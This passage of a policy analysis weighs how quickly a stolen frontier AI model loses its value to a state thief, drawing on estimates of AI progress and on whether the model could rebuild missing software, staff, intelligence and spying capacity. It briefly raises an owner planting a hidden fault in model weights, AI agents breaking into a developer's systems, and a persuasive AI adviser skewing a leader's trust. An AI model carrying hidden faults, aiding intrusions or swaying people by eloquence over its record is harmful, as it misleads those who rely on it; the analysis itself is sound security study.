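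On these assumptions, free models overtake the stolen copy after only six months. A thief gains the most time by stealing a model that is far ahead of any free model, such as one its developer has not released.

An owner can also gain time by using new models before anyone else. Elbaum argues that with early access, the Pentagon would already be introducing the next model by the time a rival had finished cloning the last. A recent US executive order provides for voluntary early access by the federal government up to 30 days before a model's public release. If A's score doubled every year, 30 days would be worth only about 3 per cent under the square-root rule, which helps explain why Elbaum wants the government to have months.

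### How fast does a stolen copy age?

Leading models have recently been improving faster, so a stolen copy probably becomes outdated sooner. The most direct evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying the pace of progress at Anthropic.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on a general index of ability since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the old rate, a model stolen in October 2025 would have been as outdated after one year as a stolen model used to be after about two. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old one, in which case one year would be equivalent to about 16 months or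 three years at the old rate.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. The difference matters to a thief because the best free models come from other developers. If those developers are speeding up less than Anthropic, a stolen Claude would quickly fall behind the newest Claude but stay ahead of free models for longer.

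Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that more complex work may not be improving as fast. Whether to recall troops from leave is a question without a clear answer, so advice on it may be improving more slowly.

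Other measures of progress give different speeds. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. For recent models, this length doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. If a stolen copy could handle one-hour tasks, the owner's model a year later might handle ten-hour tasks. On Metaculus's forecasting questions, which are closer to the questions a leader asks, models gained about 0.9 points a month, so a copy would be about 11 points behind after a year. Good scaffolding, which helps about as much as nine months of progress in models, would make up most of that gap, unless the owner had equally good scaffolding.

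A third measure is *pretraining loss*, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

This does not mean that copies of OpenAI's models now age seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then released two years' worth of improvements almost at once. If so, a copy stolen just before the jump would have become outdated within months, while one stolen after it might age more slowly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement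 learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A new model could therefore be much more useful than a stolen one with the same loss.

A thief may also start further behind than it realises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, and use far more computing power to run their models than outsiders can. A spy who copied the version a government had approved for its secret network would miss the developer's newer one. A thief with few chips would also get less from the same weights than an owner that could run thousands of copies to check each other's work.

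However, a thief with good researchers could use the stolen model to help build a better one. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it. The thief would still need chips to train the successor, and the owner would be using newer models for its own research. But the thief would not be stuck with an ageing copy, and a state with many strong AI researchers, such as China, could use this route.

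A stolen copy also goes out of date too slowly to protect the owner when a theft would matter most. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion and had not seen the redacted evidence. If progress were that fast, a copy stolen today would soon look primitive. But a thief who stole a model just after it had overtaken human strategists could still use it to win a negotiation or a war the following month, even if the owner had something better by the end of the year.

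### Could the stolen model build what the thief lacks?

The strongest objection to a lasting residual edge is that a sufficiently capable model could produce its own complements. It could write the connecting software, train the staff, work out other states' secrets from public data and help to recruit spies. In the invented contest, B's complements would then rise soon after the theft, and A's remaining lead might last months instead of years.

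Kruus and colleagues make a version of this argument. They write that researchers have paid too little attention to a country with "CIA analysts in a data-center", meaning AI systems that combine huge amounts of varied data as human analysts do now. On this view, a state with few analysts could get thousands by copying a file. They also ran a preliminary experiment on how much AI helps with such analysis, and classified the factual questions these systems will be able to answer.

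Forethought's *Design sketches* describes tools that would let anyone get a forecast as good as a top human forecaster's, as easily as they search the web. Other tools would play out the consequences of a decision or produce professional political analysis on demand. Forethought hopes these tools will help society as a whole, but acknowledges that they could empower unsavoury users as much or more. If everyone had them, good analysis would become like the gamblers' statistics, which everyone needs but which no longer give anyone an edge.

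How far the objection succeeds depends on which complement the thief is missing.

### Software would come quickly, permission might not

Software is the easiest part to rebuild. A model that could outperform human strategists could presumably write connectors for the thief's databases, test them and adapt the workflow to the thief's ministries. It could also translate old records, correct inconsistent dates and match different spellings of a name, which would make the thief's own government data more useful. But it could not recover information that nobody collected. If a ministry did not record last year's fuel deliveries, the model could not use them as a baseline for this year's.

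Faster software also cannot shorten the time spent waiting for other things. A commenter on METR researcher Kwa's post about AI research points out that if programmers spend half their time on work other than coding, even instant coding can at most double what they produce.

The same reasoning applies to an advisory system. Suppose B needs 24 months to halve the gap in complements, and spends 12 on work that an AI can do and 12 waiting for approvals, equipment and real crises. An AI that worked ten times as fast as people would cut the total to 13.2 months, and an infinitely fast one to 12. With the ten-times-as-fast AI, A's lead after two years would be 1.10 instead of 1.19. The speed-up would be much greater if B spent hardly any of the 24 months waiting.

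Some of the waiting is for legal authority. A law may forbid an intelligence service to search tax or medical records, and although a model can draft a new law, it cannot pass one. A parliament may debate such a law for years, whereas an autocrat could order every ministry to open its files within days. The ministries might still hide embarrassing records or send incomplete ones, and the model would have trouble noticing what was missing.

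Security approval might take longer for a stolen model than for a home-made one, because the owner could have planted a fault in it. The thief could use the model to help inspect itself, but would not want to rely on the result. The more databases the thief connected to the model, the more harm a hidden fault could do.

### Staff could learn faster, except from real crises

A capable model could tutor each analyst individually by explaining the evidence behind a forecast, inventing hundreds of realistic crises for practice and pointing out the analyst's habitual mistakes.

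A model used to train analysts would be poor at exposing its own mistakes. If it wrongly treats every spring military exercise as preparation for war, the practice crises it generates will probably contain the same error, and analysts who train on them will learn it. Only real events can correct the error, and wars between major powers are too rare to provide enough of them.

The leader's trust has the same limit. A model can explain its advice clearly, and might be very persuasive, but neither shows that the advice is right. The leader would still need a record of 100 or more resolved questions, and a better model would not make those questions resolve sooner. A persuasive adviser could even make the leader's trust less well calibrated, because the leader might follow it for its eloquence rather than its record.

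### Which secrets could a model work out from public data?

A model might replace some spies by combining public clues. According to an estimate in CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, the world produces more than 400 million terabytes of data a day, far more than any human staff could read.

In the mobilisation example, one good source inside the defence ministry raised the estimate from 30 to 79 per cent. Suppose the thief has no such source but finds five public clues, such as railway traffic and cancelled leave. Each clue is weak, appearing before 60 per cent of mobilisations and 40 per cent of the time otherwise. One clue alone raises the estimate to only 39 per cent. If all five appear and are independent, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, so together they multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise the estimate to 76 per cent, almost as high as the state's estimate with its source.

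This method is weak because it assumes that the clues are independent. During a large exercise, an army would fill the railways, cancel leave and use up fuel all at once, so the five clues might contain little more information than one. A better model would be more likely to notice this, but it could not supply the missing independent evidence. Public clues also reveal preparations better than intentions. If the president has told only two advisers that the mobilisation is a bluff, the trains will look the same as they would before a war.

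A stolen model may contain some useful data. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that personal data collected for advertising and web searches is also valuable for surveillance and military targeting, and that commercial models absorb some of it in training. The thief would therefore get a small part of the complements along with the weights, but the data would probably be fragmentary and would stop when training ended.

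A state that knew its rivals relied on public data could also corrupt that data. Mulligan imagines a government that uses AI to generate ten fake phone calls for each real call of intelligence value. If a rival intercepted them all, only one call in 11 would be genuine. Good enough fakes might fool even an excellent model, but a human source inside the government might know which calls were real. A thief that replaced its spies with a model would be especially exposed to this deception.

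Physical collection would improve more slowly than analysis, though AI might speed it up too. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. In that scenario, before the last of 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, science would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service. A thief that made such discoveries could skip a generation of equipment and might find submarines that the owner believed were hidden. But it would still have to manufacture the sensors and put them in the sea, and military construction can be slow, as the Columbia-class submarines show.

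In the meantime, the thief could buy commercial satellite images. But the seller could refuse, and its records would show which places the thief was watching.

### Would AI make it easier to steal the rest?

A thief could use the stolen model to go after the owner's secrets, probably most quickly through cyber attacks. The AI agents that got into Anthropic's business systems in October 2026 needed less than 12 hours, though they did not reach the model weights. A more capable model might break into a government's document store, giving the thief an archive and, for as long as the intrusion lasted, a feed of new documents. A network with no outside connection would be much harder to break into.

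AI can also help with human spying. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from a US think tank, describes AI as both an existential challenge to traditional human intelligence and a rare opportunity to transform it. According to Mulligan, a model could study a potential recruit's social media and suggest how to approach them, which topics to avoid and how to answer objections. It could also choose meeting places, plan routes that expose anyone following the spy, and help check whether an agent is honest. One AI system distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, although Mulligan expects it to do worse in the field.

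The same technology helps those who catch spies. Cameras already record intelligence officers' movements, and AI can search those recordings for suspicious patterns that no human team would have time to find. Mulligan expects small drones to follow known officers around the clock. A spy who drops a paper cup containing a memory card still looks much like anyone else littering, but a security service could investigate every piece of litter dropped by someone it already suspected.

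AI would also attract false informants. With a model's help, a minor official who knows nothing important could invent a steady supply of plausible secrets and sell them to the thief. The thief would have to test each new source over months or years, as intelligence services do now. AI could help a state find and persuade more recruits, but a genuine recruit might still need years to rise to a position with access to the leader's plans.

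### What if the owner uses the model in the same way?

The owner can also use the model to improve its own complements, and has had longer to do so. Whether this preserves its lead depends on the kind of help the model gives.

In the invented contest, A has a complements score of 4 and B has a score of 2. If the model adds 4 points to each, the scores become 8 and 6, and A's lead under the square-root rule falls from 1.41 to 1.15. Basic training and connecting software might work this way, because a state that starts with nothing gains as much from them as one that starts with a lot. If the model instead doubles each score, the scores become 8 and 4, and A's lead stays at 1.41. Better analysis of secret reports might work this way, because a state with twice as many good sources has twice as much for the model to analyse.
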